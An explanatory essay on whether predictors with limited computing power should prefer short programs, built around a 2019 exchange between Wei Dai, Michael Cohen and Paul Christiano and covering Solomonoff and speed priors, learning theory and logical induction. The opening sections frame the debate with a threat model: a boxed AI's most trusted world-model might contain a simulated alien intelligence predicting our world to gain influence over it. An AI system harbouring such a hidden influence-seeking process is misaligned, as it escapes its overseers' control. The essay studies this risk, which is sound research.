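# Whether to prefer short algorithms when predicting a world with more computing power than your own

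## The question and what is needed to follow it

Theories of prediction often treat each program on a list of computer programs as a hypothesis about where the data come from, and assign it a weight, which is how far to trust it before any data arrive. Many of these theories assign more weight to shorter programs. This preference is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the old advice to prefer simple explanations. Its best-known form, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, assumes unlimited computing power. In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked the AI researcher Michael Cohen "why favor short algorithms?" when predicting "a computationally richer universe", meaning one with more computing power than the predictor. Dai suggested using intelligence to look for the best algorithm, or for better and better ones, whatever their length.

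The exchange took place in the comments under Cohen's post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), which presented a design for an AI system that would work in a sealed room and have no incentive to seek power outside it. Dai feared that the system's most trusted model of its surroundings might contain a simulated alien intelligence. The alien would live in a simpler world than ours and predict our world to gain influence over it. Dai and Cohen were arguing about how such an alien would make its predictions.

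Cohen replied that anyone with an endless list of algorithms has to favour some of them. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, sided with Dai, using an argument about what a scientist can work out from simple physics. Both won prize money that Cohen had offered for good comments, Dai for the point that simulated aliens might have a short description, and Christiano for the point that they could turn simple models of the world into fast approximations. The same question arises without the aliens, for any forecaster with less computing power than the thing it forecasts.

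Suppose a world outputs a 0 or a 1 every second, with no visible pattern. A 1,000-bit rule generates the sequence exactly, but computing each new bit takes a trillion steps. A million-bit table of shortcuts predicts each bit from the recent ones in only a thousand steps. It gives a 99 percent probability to one of the two values, and that value comes up 99 times in 100.

The numbers are invented, but the situation is familiar. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an introductory dialogue, gives the example of chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a short program that would play perfectly on an infinitely fast computer by following every line of play to its end. A computer beat the world champion 47 years later, after hardware had become faster and programmers had found ways to skip lines of play and to judge a position without playing it out.

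### Programs and their lengths

A predictor is anything that takes past observations and gives probabilities for the next one. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) treats it as a function from finite strings of 0s and 1s to probabilities for the next bit. Bits can encode most other kinds of data, so the definition applies widely. A standard score for a predictor is its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that came next. With logarithms to base 2, a predictor that always gives 0 and 1 equal probability loses 1 bit per observation. The table of shortcuts loses about 0.014 bits when it is right and 6.6 when it is wrong, or 0.08 on average, while the exact rule loses nothing.

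A program is an algorithm written out for some machine. Its length is the number of bits needed to write it for a fixed universal machine, a computer that can run any program. This length depends on the language. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) uses a toy language with five instructions and a halt symbol. Each of the six symbols takes log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, so a program of ten instructions and a halt is 29 bits long after rounding up.

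The machine must be fixed because somebody could build a computer with the whole million-bit table wired in behind a two-bit instruction, and on that computer the program for the table would be far shorter than the one for the rule. Moving from one universal machine to another provably changes the length of the shortest program for a task by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two. But Sterkenburg warns that this constant can still matter, because for any given sequence, a suitably chosen second machine can make the difference as large as one likes.

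Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, accept that the choice can determine the predictions when there are few data, but reply that its influence fades as data accumulate. They add that a predictor can start with a long record of existing scientific knowledge, so it never has to predict from few data. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, objects that this reply holds only for the ideal, uncomputable version of the theory. Computable approximations do not always converge on one another, and a predictor with limited resources can use only approximations.

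### Weights before and after the data

A prior is the set of weights that a predictor gives to its hypotheses before taking the data into account. The weights are positive and add up to at most 1. The posterior is the set of weights afterwards, and Bayes' rule connects the two. If program *i* has prior weight *w*(*i*) and gave the observed data *x* a probability of *p*ᵢ(*x*), its new weight is

$$w(i \mid x) = \frac{w(i)\,p_i(x)}{\sum_j w(j)\,p_j(x)}$$

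A program that gave high probability to what happened gains weight relative to programs that did not. The predictor can then average the forecasts of all the programs by weight, or use only the program with the highest posterior. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, the paper that grew out of Cohen's post, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe a system that plans each episode of work with its single most probable model of the world. Its plans therefore depend heavily on which program has the highest posterior. They concede that the design is wildly impractical, since it has to simulate the entire world alongside many rival models.

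A length bias is a prior whose weights fall as program length grows. Solomonoff's universal prior is the standard case, and it gives a program of length *l* a weight of about 2⁻ˡ. The figure comes from a thought experiment with a coin. Feed a universal machine with random coin flips in place of a program, and the chance of hitting on a given program of *l* bits is 2⁻ˡ. The prior probability of a string *x* is then the chance that the machine's output begins with *x*:

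$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-l(p)}$$

Here *U* is the machine, and the sum runs over the programs *p* whose output starts with *x*. In the toy language above, each ten-instruction program gets a weight of 2⁻²⁹, about one part in 537 million. There are nearly 9.8 million such programs, and together they get under 2 percent. Occam's razor doesn't require the weights to fall at this particular rate. Marcus Hutter's non-technical guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* notes that any decreasing function of complexity would favour simple strings.

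The effect of a length bias is easiest to see with just two programs, the table of shortcuts and a 100-bit program that always predicts fifty-fifty. The universal prior gives the table a starting weight smaller by a factor of about 2 to the power 999,900. Each observation closes 0.92 bits of that gap on average, so the table needs nearly 1.1 million observations to catch up. At one observation a second, that takes twelve and a half days, during which the clearly better predictor has almost no influence on the predictions. With equal starting weights, it would have pulled ahead within seconds.

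This arithmetic rests on a general guarantee. Sterkenburg shows that, on any sequence, a predictor that averages over a pool of programs accumulates at most −log₂ *w*(*i*) bits more loss than program *i*, where *w*(*i*) is the program's prior weight. Under the universal prior, this bound is about the program's length in bits, which is a thousand for the rule and a million for the table.

Once the exact rule is back in the pool, it starts 900 bits behind the fifty-fifty program, gains one bit on it per observation, and draws level after fifteen minutes. Soon after, it has nearly all the weight. The table never catches up with the rule, because the rule started far ahead and makes no mistakes. By the standard of the universal prior, this is a complete success.

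### Running time, and what "richer" means

The universal prior weights a program by its length and ignores its running time, the number of steps it takes to produce its answer. A short program that runs for a trillion steps gets the same weight as one of equal length that finishes at once. No computer can calculate the prior exactly, and Sterkenburg explains that the usual approximations limit things like the number of computation steps. Researchers who care about running time can weight programs differently. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning* records two figures for each output, one that depends only on length, after Solomonoff, and one that also penalises time, after the mathematician Leonid Levin. A prior that lowers a program's weight for running time as well as length is called a speed prior, and there are several versions.

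A budget is the number of computation steps, or the amount of memory, that a predictor can use for each prediction. If the predictor in the example has a budget of a million steps, the table uses a thousandth of it, and the rule needs a million times the budget.

A world is richer than a predictor when simulating it exactly takes more computation than the predictor has available. Richness does not depend on how complicated the world's laws are; the rule in the example fits on a few lines. It does depend on the predictor, and one that could run two trillion steps per prediction could run the rule and would not need the table. Predictors with less computing power have to use the table, which is a fast approximation, an algorithm that predicts a richer world imperfectly but with the computation available.

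### Three questions inside Dai's question

Does a predictor have to prefer some algorithms to others at all, or could it give every program, including the rule, the table and the fifty-fifty program, the same weight before the first bit arrives? Cohen's reply about the endless list is first of all about this question. If the weights cannot be equal, it remains open which programs should get the larger ones.

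Whether the preference has to be for shortness is a separate question. Suppose an engineer studies the rule, derives the table from it, and has good grounds for expecting the table to be right 99 times in 100. She might rank the table above every other program she has the computing power to run, including thousands of shorter ones. We can call this a reasoned order, meaning a ranking of algorithms by how well she has reason to expect them to predict. It is a preference, but length appears to play no part in it.

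Sterkenburg points out, however, that any predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length. With enough freedom in choosing the code, one can therefore redescribe the engineer's ranking as a preference for short programs. "Prefer short programs" would then rule out no ranking, so the claim has content only if we choose the machine before the ranking.

A person might accept a length bias for a predictor with unlimited computing power but reject it for one with a budget of a million steps per prediction. Another might hold that the budget only rules out programs that exceed it and leaves the order of the rest unchanged. In the example, the budget rules out the rule but not the table, and the two people disagree about whether the table's million bits should still count against it. Dai raises this issue with the phrase "computationally richer", and an argument about predictors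 in general that doesn't mention their resources may not address it.

### Short what?

"Short" is also ambiguous, because at least three different things have a length.

| | Length | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| The world's own rule | 1,000 bits | a trillion steps per prediction |
| The predictor finally used (the table) | 1,000,000 bits | a thousand steps per prediction |
| The procedure that finds that predictor | say 5,000 bits | unknown, but paid once |

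The finding procedure might consist of the 1,000-bit rule plus 4,000 bits of instructions for working out shortcuts from it. It only has to run once, whereas the rule or the table has to run again for every prediction. That single run could still take a long time, and we can't tell how long from the procedure's length of 5,000 bits. If it checks candidate tables against the rule by brute force, each bit it checks takes a trillion steps. If it can reason about the rule without running it, as a mathematician does when replacing a long sum with a formula, it may need far fewer steps.

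The table is a million bits long when written out, but the procedure that finds and prints it is a description of only 5,000 bits. The universal prior ignores running time, so it counts a program that first runs the procedure and then consults the table as short. A prior that penalizes running time may treat that program differently, depending on whether the penalty includes the time spent on the search.

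"Short algorithms predict best" could mean that the world runs on a simple rule, that the program making the forecasts should be small, or that a simple method of discovery is enough to find a good one, so people can easily talk past one another. Christiano's argument depends on the difference between the first and second rows of the table. In his question, Dai mentions at most two of the lengths. The algorithm that may be of any length is the predictor finally used. The intelligence that searches for it belongs in the bottom row, and he did not say how long it could be.

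## An endless list of algorithms: must some be favoured, and must they be the short ones?

Cohen replied to Dai that the available algorithms form a countable list, with a first member, a second, a third and so on without end. "What choice do you have but to favor the ones at the beginning?" he asked. He added that any computable reordering of the list amounts to choosing another universal machine, on which the early algorithms are again the short ones. Dai's intelligent searcher also could not pick the best algorithm on the list, because a search for the maximum of an infinite list may never halt.

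Programs form such a list because each one is a finite string of bits. If we list the one-bit strings, then the two-bit strings, then the three-bit strings, and so on, every program appears at some finite position.

### Why the weights cannot all be equal

With a finite number of hypotheses, equal weights are possible and often sensible. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads either one time in three or two times in three. Someone who knows nothing else about the coin has no reason to prefer either hypothesis, so each gets a weight of one half.

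Equal weights don't work on an endless list of programs. If every program gets the same positive weight, say one in a million, the weights of the first million and one already add up to more than 1. If every program gets zero, none can ever gain weight, because Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by a factor that depends on the data.

So the weights must differ, and they must also thin out. Add them up from the top of the list. The running total never falls and never passes 1, so it approaches some limit *S*. Now choose any small amount ε. At some place *N* the running total comes within ε of *S*, and the infinitely many programs after *N* then share less than ε between them:

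$$\sum_{i>N} w(i) \;=\; S-\sum_{i\le N} w(i) \;<\; \varepsilon$$

The predictor can choose how slowly this happens. For example, Cohen said that one could put half the weight on the first billion programs instead of the first thousand, but that the number could not be infinite.

A halving prior gives program *i* a weight of 2⁻ⁱ, so the first program gets half the total, the first ten get 99.9 percent, and the thirty-first gets about one part in 2.1 billion. A flat prior spreads half the total evenly over the first billion programs, giving each one part in two billion. This is less than the halving prior gives each of the first thirty programs, but more than it gives any of the others up to the billionth. The extra loss against program *i* is guaranteed to be at most −log₂ *w*(*i*) bits. With the halving prior, that limit is a thousand bits for the thousandth program and a billion bits for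 the billionth, while with the flat prior it is under 31 bits for any of the first billion. The flat prior's other half must go to later programs. If the second billion share a quarter of the total, the third billion an eighth, and so on, the limit rises by one bit for every billion places.

If the predictor knows that the true rule is deterministic and is among the first billion, it can put all its weight on those rules. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that with equal weights on a finite class, the number of wrong predictions is at most the base-2 logarithm of the size of the class, so a billion rules allow at most 29 errors. This is because each time the weighted majority is wrong, the predictor can discard at least half of the remaining weight. No method can guarantee fewer errors in general, because if the class contains all 2^*n*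 strings of *n* bits, for any predictor there is a string in the class that makes it wrong at all *n* steps.

### "Early" and "short"

The proof that the weights must approach zero doesn't depend on the programs' lengths. It works for the list in any order, including one that starts with the million-bit table of shortcuts. A predictor could give that table a weight of one half and divide the other half among the remaining programs. The weights would still add up to 1, and the table would have more weight than any short program.

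Long programs in general can't have large weights, though. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits, and their weights add up to at most 1, so the average weight is at most 2^−1,000,000. The universal prior already gives each of them about that much, so treating all lengths alike doesn't raise the table's weight. Suppose a predictor spreads half its weight evenly over every string of up to a million bits. The table now has the same weight as the 100-bit program that always predicts fifty-fifty, but that weight is 2^−1,000,002, slightly less than the table had before. The predictor could still lose a million bits more than the table. A long program gains weight only if the predictor singles it out from the others of its length, which requires a reason.

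"Regardless of the length" in Dai's question must therefore mean that something other than length decides how much weight each program gets, since it can't mean weighting all programs equally.

### Changing the order and changing the machine

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved an exact counterpart to Cohen's remark about reshuffling. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* shows that two ways of building a prior produce exactly the same set of priors, apart from the value for the empty string. The first is the universal mixture, which gives a positive weight to every source of data that a program can at least approximate from below. The weights can take any values that a program can also approximate from below, as long as they add up to at most 1. The second is Solomonoff's method of feeding coin flips to a universal machine. Researchers already knew that the resulting priors agree up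 to a constant factor.

Getting weights from a universal machine is easier than getting a universal machine from weights. A program for a universal machine starts with a code that specifies a machine to imitate, and the rest is input for that machine. If the code has *c* bits, coin flips produce it with probability 2⁻ᶜ, which is the imitated machine's weight.

We can turn the weights into a machine by writing each weight as a sum of powers of one half. A weight of 3/8, for instance, is 1/4 plus 1/8, so the source with that weight gets one codeword of two bits and another of three. If the weights add up to no more than 1, we can choose the codewords so that none is the beginning of another. A machine that reads these codewords and imitates the matching source has the required prior.

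The engineer who trusts the table can build her machine in one step. If a program starts with 0, the machine runs the table, and if it starts with 1, the machine runs the rest as an ordinary program. The table now takes one bit, and every other program grows by one bit. Suppose nothing shorter than a million bits does the table's job on the old machine. Then the constant that bounds how much longer a program must become is one bit when moving from the old machine to the new one, and at least 999,999 bits when moving back.

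*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that averaging over all the machines doesn't avoid having to choose one, because a universal mixture of Solomonoff priors is itself the Solomonoff prior of some single machine.

Cohen was therefore right that anyone who uses a computable weighting of all the programs is committed to a machine, but this does not rule out any such weighting. Christiano granted that using reasoning to rank algorithms only puts them in a new order, but he denied that the order was arbitrary.

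### Learning needs some order

Someone who has tested a million algorithms can't rule out that the next one is better, so a search for the best never ends without a stopping rule. Dai had allowed for this by speaking of "increasingly better algorithms". A searcher can use the best one found so far and keep looking. Cohen replied that a computable sequence of improvements is just one more computable algorithm. Dai agreed, and said this algorithm was the alien itself, working out how to predict the richer world.

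Gilboa and Samuelson (2009), in *Preferring Simplicity*, use a model to show why a learner needs to rank theories even with unlimited computing power and memory. Their learner predicts a sequence of bits by choosing a theory at each step, and scores 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. In the basic version, the sequence follows a deterministic rule that is among the countably many theories the learner can consider. One kind of learner has no preference among the theories that match all the data so far. Another kind picks the matching theory that comes first in a fixed order. In the long run, the learner with the fixed order averages 1 and the other averages 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

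They illustrate the difference with two commuters whose record of whether a bus ran in six successive half-days is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means it ran. Sally expects the alternation to continue. Lisa, who cares only about fit, adopts the theory that the record follows the binary digits of 43/128, so she expects a bus in the next period and none in the five after it. Her theory fits the record just as well as Sally's. Any theory that fits has an alternative that agrees with it about the past but makes the opposite prediction for the next period, so fit alone can't settle what to expect.

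The ordered learner succeeds because only finitely many theories come before the true one, and each wrong prediction eliminates the theory that produced it. If the true theory is in *n*th place, with no ties, the learner makes at most *n* − 1 mistakes, and it keeps the true theory once it reaches it.

Sticking with a theory until it fails is not enough. Gilboa and Samuelson construct a case in which a learner does this and still scores 0.5, because its rule for choosing replacements never picks the true theory. The learner succeeds if it draws each replacement from a fixed distribution that gives every theory a positive weight, but that distribution is a prior. Random errors in the data make an ordering of theories even more necessary. A learner that insists on a perfect fit will eventually reject the true theory, so it has to tolerate some misfit, and it then needs both an ordering and a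 preference for theories with a steady record.

The order in this model need not depend on length. The proof requires only that each theory have finitely many others ahead of it or tied with it. Gilboa and Samuelson call the order "simplicity", but they say it could equally come from a Bayesian prior, taste or social norms. They also measure success by a long-run average, which ignores how long the learner takes, so an order that puts the true theory in ten-billionth place scores as well as one that puts it first. The model therefore supports Cohen's claim that a predictor has to favour something, but gives no reason to favour short programs.

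### Few candidates or short ones?

Some theorems in machine learning seem to favour short rules. According to these theorems, a rule with a short description that classifies a sample of cases correctly will probably classify new cases correctly too. Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, accepts the theorems but argues that the proofs rely on there being few short strings, not on shortness itself. Anyone who finds a good rule among the short strings has searched only a small set, and any other set as small would give the same guarantee.

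Shalizi numbers all possible rules and, for a sample of *n* cases, considers only those numbered $m^{m^m}$, where *m* is a prime no larger than *n*. Most of these rules are enormous. With 1,000 cases there are 168 of them. A rule that is wrong in 1 percent of cases has about one chance in 23,000 of fitting the whole sample by luck, so the chance that any rule at least that bad fits it is at most 168 in 23,000, or about 0.7 percent. The calculation would be the same for 168 very short rules.

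Someone who favours short algorithms could reply that these rules are short after all, since the phrase "rule number $m^{m^m}$" takes little more space than *m* itself. But these names are short because the set of rules is small, and the members of any small set can be given short names if the set is fixed in advance. Eight bits are enough to number 168 rules, even if each is a million random bits long.

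If the engineer derives the table from the world's rule before looking at the data, she is testing a single candidate, and a good record over the next 1,000 observations is as much evidence for the table as it would be for a ten-bit program. If she instead adjusts a million free bits until they match 1,000 observations, the match is no evidence for the table, because she could have matched any other 1,000 observations equally well.

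### The case for length when computation is free

The main argument for the universal prior is a bound that Solomonoff proved in 1978 on the total error it can ever make. Hutter gives a short proof for a deterministic world. Let *w* be the prior weight of the true rule, and let *p*ₜ be the probability that the predictor gives to the bit that actually comes at step *t*. Then

$$\sum_{t}(1-p_t)\;\le\;-\sum_{t}\ln p_t\;=\;-\ln(p_1p_2p_3\cdots)\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

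The first step holds because 1 − *p* is never larger than −ln *p*. The logarithms then add up to the logarithm of a product, the probability that the predictor gave in advance to the whole sequence. That probability is at least *w*, because the true rule alone contributes *w* to the average.

Program length affects the error bound through *w*. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states the general result that the universal prior gives any data at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that their true source gives them, where *K* is the length of the shortest program for that source. The total error is therefore at most *K* ln 2, or about 0.69 *K*.

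For the 1,000-bit rule, the probabilities that the predictor gives to wrong bits add up to at most 693 over all time. Each time it gives the wrong bit a probability above one half, it incurs more than one bit of log loss, so it can make fewer than 1,000 such mistakes in an endless sequence. The bound doesn't limit when they occur. If the world involves chance, a similar bound applies on average to the gap between the predicted and true probabilities, so that gap shrinks to zero.

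The same proof works for any prior, with *w* as the weight that prior gives the truth. Hutter prefers weights based on program length because a rival computable weighting can give a source more weight by at most a constant factor, which is the same for every source. Someone with no idea which world to expect therefore loses at most a fixed number of bits by using program length. But the constant depends on the length of the program needed to compute the rival weighting. A weighting that gives the table one half has the table written into it, so the fixed number can then be about a million.

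Solomonoff's bound assumes that the world follows a rule that some program can compute or approximate, which is hard to verify. Sterkenburg, in the 2026 review, quotes the statistician Schervish's remark that nature is not, as far as he knows, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". A second argument requires only that statisticians face these restrictions. An average can fall only so far behind any member of its pool, whatever produced the sequence it is predicting. If the pool contains all computable predictors, it contains every method of prediction that anybody could write down. The average then keeps up with each of them to within a constant, even in a world that no program could generate. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, finds it much more natural to treat computability as a limit on our reasoning than on the universe.

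On this reading, the programs in the pool are ways of predicting the world and don't have to be true descriptions of it, so the table of shortcuts belongs there as much as the exact rule does.

No computer can carry out this averaging. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can do as well as every other computable predictor. A program can compute a series of approximations that converge on each prediction of Solomonoff's version, but the user never learns how close the latest one is. As Sterkenburg points out in the review, anyone who wants a forecast has to decide when to stop approximating, and if a program makes that decision, the resulting predictor is no longer universal.

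### Does the bound justify a preference for simplicity?

Sterkenburg's 2016 paper refutes an argument that some writers have taken as a proof of Occam's razor. The argument, based on Solomonoff's bound, is that his predictors prefer simple continuations of the data and reliably converge on the truth, so a preference for simplicity must lead to the truth. The paper uses a theorem of Wood and colleagues, which shows that Solomonoff's predictors are exactly the computably weighted mixtures of sources that programs can approximate. They can therefore be described without mentioning simplicity, as predictors that assume a source of this kind. The proof of reliability makes the same assumption, so the two premises show only that predictors which assume a computable source do well when the source is computable.

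Any other prior passes the same test, since a Bayesian predictor converges on the truth whenever the truth has a positive weight. The 2026 review adds that priors need not even be defined by program length. If the universal machine's input comes from flips of a biased coin, say one that lands heads nine times in ten, a suitable choice of machines gives exactly the same set of priors. With that coin, a run of ten heads has a probability of 35 percent and a single tail only 10 percent, so a longer input can be more probable than a shorter one.

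So the bound doesn't show that simple theories are more likely to be true. The bound still holds. A predictor that gives the truth a weight of 2^−1,000 will make fewer than 1,000 mistakes, and one that gives it much less weight has no such guarantee. But the weight depends on the machine, and the theory doesn't specify which machine to use. Sterkenburg recounts that Solomonoff long saw this dependence as a serious flaw and looked for an objective machine, but in his later writings accepted the choice as subjective, a way of putting in what the predictor already knows.

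Defenders of the theory can still call it an ideal that real predictors should approximate. Sterkenburg doubts that this advice has much content. Any working prediction method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's if one designs the universal machine and the limit on computation to fit it. The theory also recommends all the universal priors equally, because they are reliable in a way that no computable approximation is, and it offers no guidance on which approximations will do better in the short run. In his view, the advice amounts to little more than considering as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks it is more useful to accept that every real learning method has a bias and to think hard about which bias suits the problem.

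A predictor limited to a million steps faces that choice. Without the 1,000-bit rule, the limit of 1,000 mistakes no longer applies. If the predictor weights programs by their length on an ordinary machine, it may lose up to a million bits more than the table does, or about 5,000 more if it has enough steps to run the procedure that finds the table. If it gives the table a starting weight of one half, it can lose at most one bit more than the table. Both sets of weights come from Solomonoff priors for different machines, with the programs that need too many steps left out. Any reason to prefer one set has to come from the information the predictor has about the table.

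## A scientist in a poorer world: short physics, long approximation

Christiano argued for long algorithms using the example of a scientist who works out the physics of a world and then builds fast methods for predicting it. The laws of physics take *n* bits to write down. A good fast approximation takes *N* bits, far more than *n*, because it is full of special cases and rules of thumb. A length-biased predictor therefore gives the approximation a starting weight of about 2^−*N*, whereas the scientist needs *n* bits to arrive at the laws and can deduce the approximation from them.

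Christiano immediately qualified this. A length-biased predictor's pool also includes a program that does what the scientist does and is only *n* bits plus a constant long. He and Dai expected this program to end up with most of the weight, which was their worry about Cohen's design. Cohen agreed that such a program would be short. They still disagreed about whether the scientist had any real advantage over a length bias, and about who must supply the computation for the deduction.

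### What the short route saves

In the world of the trillion-step rule, suppose we compare the table of shortcuts with a crude 1,000-bit predictor instead of the program that always predicts fifty-fifty. The crude predictor fits the budget and is right about 97 times in 100. The table gains about 0.1 bit on it per observation.

A third program, 11,000 bits long, contains the world's rule, some methods for reasoning about the rule, and a copy of the crude predictor, which it uses until it has worked out the table. After that, it predicts as the table does. Under the universal prior, each program starts behind the rival by the difference in their lengths.

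| | Length in bits | Bits behind the rival | Observations needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The table, written out | 1,000,000 | 999,000 | about 10 million |
| The program that reasons its way to the table | 11,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

At one observation a second, the first route takes about 116 days and the second takes 28 hours. The universal prior gets the benefit of the second route automatically, because its guarantee depends on the shortest program that predicts the sequence. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) states this guarantee for deterministic sequences.

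The 28-hour figure excludes the time spent reasoning. Suppose the crude predictor uses hardly any of the budget of a million steps per prediction. If the reasoning takes a trillion steps, the program can spread it over a million observations and catch up with the rival after 1.1 million observations. If the reasoning takes about ten trillion steps, the program loses its advantage because the written-out table will have caught up by then too.

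Ten trillion steps are also just enough to run the exact rule for ten bits, so the program can't find the table by brute force and has to look for regularities in the rule. Christiano's argument assumes that the rule has such regularities, which may not be true of every rule.

Learning the rule is harder still. To update on the data in the ordinary way, a predictor has to calculate what each candidate rule implies about them. Checking one candidate against 1,000 observations takes a thousand trillion steps, which is all the computation the predictor has for a billion predictions. Physicists get round this problem by testing their laws on systems simple enough to calculate, such as the hydrogen atom, and then trusting the same laws for systems too complex to calculate. A scientist with little computing power could not do this in a world without such simple systems. But some programs in the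 pool, including the 11,000-bit one, already have the right rule written in.

Cohen also thought that a general reasoner that had found a good algorithm would run it more slowly than a machine built for that algorithm alone. "The more general a system is," he wrote, "the less well it can do any particular task." Christiano replied that building in the innermost part of one loop would recover nearly all the lost time. In the example, the slowdown hardly matters because the table uses only a thousandth of the budget.

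### Prior or posterior?

Cohen at first took Christiano to be saying that the aliens could ignore length and look only at speed. He argued that anyone who weights an infinite list of programs has to trade shortness against speed, so the aliens would have no advantage over Cohen's own system. Christiano answered that the scientist trades speed against how good an algorithm seems from reasoning about it. Ordering algorithms this way may be as arbitrary as ordering them by length, but it puts better models nearer the front.

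Cohen called this comparison unfair because Christiano let the scientist see past observations before ranking the algorithms, while the length-based order used none. He argued that the scientist's order is just a length-based prior after updating on the same observations, and that the scientists could not have designed their own prior around our physics either. He added that the speed prior does by brute force the same search for a fast approximation that scientists do with heuristics.

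He was right that the engineer who trusts the table has learned something about the world. But suppose a length-biased predictor has seen the same 1,000 observations. They gain the table about 100 bits on the crude rival, so the predictor still puts the table 998,900 bits behind. The engineer, who has studied the rule, may already give the table a weight of one half. The data can't explain this difference, because both have seen the same observations.

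In Christiano's explanation, the scientist first infers the physics by a Bayesian update on observations. She then judges each approximation by reasoning about how well it matches the physics, without checking its past forecasts. This second step is not a Bayesian update, so reasoning gives her a better prior over algorithms before any of them has made a forecast. He said the improvement is limited only because the speed prior itself contains programs that reason.

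The standard definition of updating bears him out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* defines the probability of *S* given *T* as the probability of both together divided by the probability of *T*. A Bayesian who learns *T*, and nothing else, adopts this as the new probability of *S*. Now let *T* be a statement that follows by logic alone, such as "a world with this rule is one where the table is right 99 times in 100". The laws of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start, so

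$$P(S \mid T)=\frac{P(S \wedge T)}{P(T)}=\frac{P(S)}{1}=P(S)$$

Proving *T* changes nothing. An ideal Bayesian never learns anything by deduction, because it already gives every consequence of its beliefs the right probability.

Cohen's account works well for a reasoner who sees every consequence of the world's rule. Once such a reasoner has identified the rule from the data, it knows how accurate the table is without further thought. But it also knows the next bit, so it doesn't need the table. The engineer needs the table because she can't work out all the consequences, and for the same reason her ranking of algorithms can improve without new data.

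### Learning without new data

*Logical omniscience* is the assumption that a reasoner already knows all the truths of logic. The usual defence is a betting argument. Suppose the engineer gives a 90 percent probability to the claim that the table will match the rule on at least 98 percent of the next million bits. The claim is true, and a bookmaker with a faster computer has checked it. She sells him a 90-cent ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. She is certain to lose 10 cents, so by this argument she is irrational.

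The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker standard in 1967, under which logical facts constrain a person's probabilities only once she knows them. The engineer's 90 percent is then reasonable until she finds a proof. The statistician I. J. Good used the name *dynamic probability* for a probability that can change through thinking alone. He was thinking of chess, where both players can see the whole board, but a player's estimate of who will win still changes as she works through the moves.

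The same thing happened in science with Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known since 1859 that it rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. In 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity accounts for the difference, and this gave physicists a strong reason to believe the theory. The observations were more than fifty years old, and Einstein had learned only a consequence of his own equations. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, and *Logical Induction* (2016) reports that Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey both suggested in 1983 that solving logical omniscience would help with it.

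A predictor can be uncertain about its own ideal answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) discusses statements of the form "the exact probability, given these data, lies between 0.9 and 1". The data and the question determine whether such a statement is true, and enough computation would reveal it. A predictor with limited resources still has to give it a probability between 0 and 1. If its approximation is off by at most 0.02, an answer of 0.95 confirms the statement, while an answer of 0.91 leaves it open. More computation narrows this margin even without new data. Cohen's reply treats the scientist's order as a posterior, but a limited predictor only has an estimate of the exact posterior, which reasoning can improve.

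*Logical Induction* formalizes Hacking's weaker standard by treating probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, and a slow theorem prover announces new theorems day after day. The prices meet the standard if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is efficient if the number of steps it needs on day *t* grows no faster than some fixed power of *t*.

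Suppose statements of a certain kind keep turning out to be true, although each proof takes years. An efficient trader who noticed the pattern could profit repeatedly by buying shares in such statements early, so to pass the test, the prices must rise before the proofs arrive. Similarly, if nearly all the earlier shortcuts the engineer derived in the same way have worked, she has good reason to trust the next one before anyone has run the rule to check it.

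*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) lists what a good reasoner of this sort should achieve. When it knows nothing relevant to a claim, it should estimate the claim's probability from how often similar claims are true. With enough time to think, it should also assign any data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's prior assigns them. The method in *Logical Induction* meets both conditions and ten others on the list.

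So probabilities can change through reasoning alone and still obey strict rules, as Christiano's argument requires. But the algorithm that sets the prices uses an endless list like Cohen's, this time of efficient traders. It gives the trader in place *k* a share of influence that shrinks like 2^−*k*, so an early place is again an advantage, although the order need not follow length. The guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. It shows that sound reasoning under logical uncertainty is possible, but it doesn't give a predictor with a million steps a way to do it.

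### A short description of the best approximation

Cohen then argued that a fast approximation might be long when written out and still have a short description. If a model of the world needs *k* steps per episode, one such approximation can be described as "the best approximation to this model that needs only log *k* steps". This description is only a constant longer than the description of the model itself. "Best" here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of extra bits a forecaster loses by using the approximation's probabilities when the original model's are correct. By this measure, the scientist could not build anything better within the same limit.

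For the trillion-step rule, log *k* is only about 40 steps, but the argument works for any limit. The description "the best million-step approximation to this rule" specifies a predictor at least as good as the table, and it takes little more than the rule's 1,000 bits. If programs are judged by length alone, it ranks above the 11,000-bit program that reasons.

Somebody still has to find the predictor that this phrase describes. Cohen accepted this, but said that anyone who reaches the approximation this way has to do it only once. A brute-force search would cover 2^1,000,000 tables, a number with 301,030 digits, each table a million bits long. Testing them on a single prediction would take a trillion steps to compute the right answer once, plus a thousand steps for each table.

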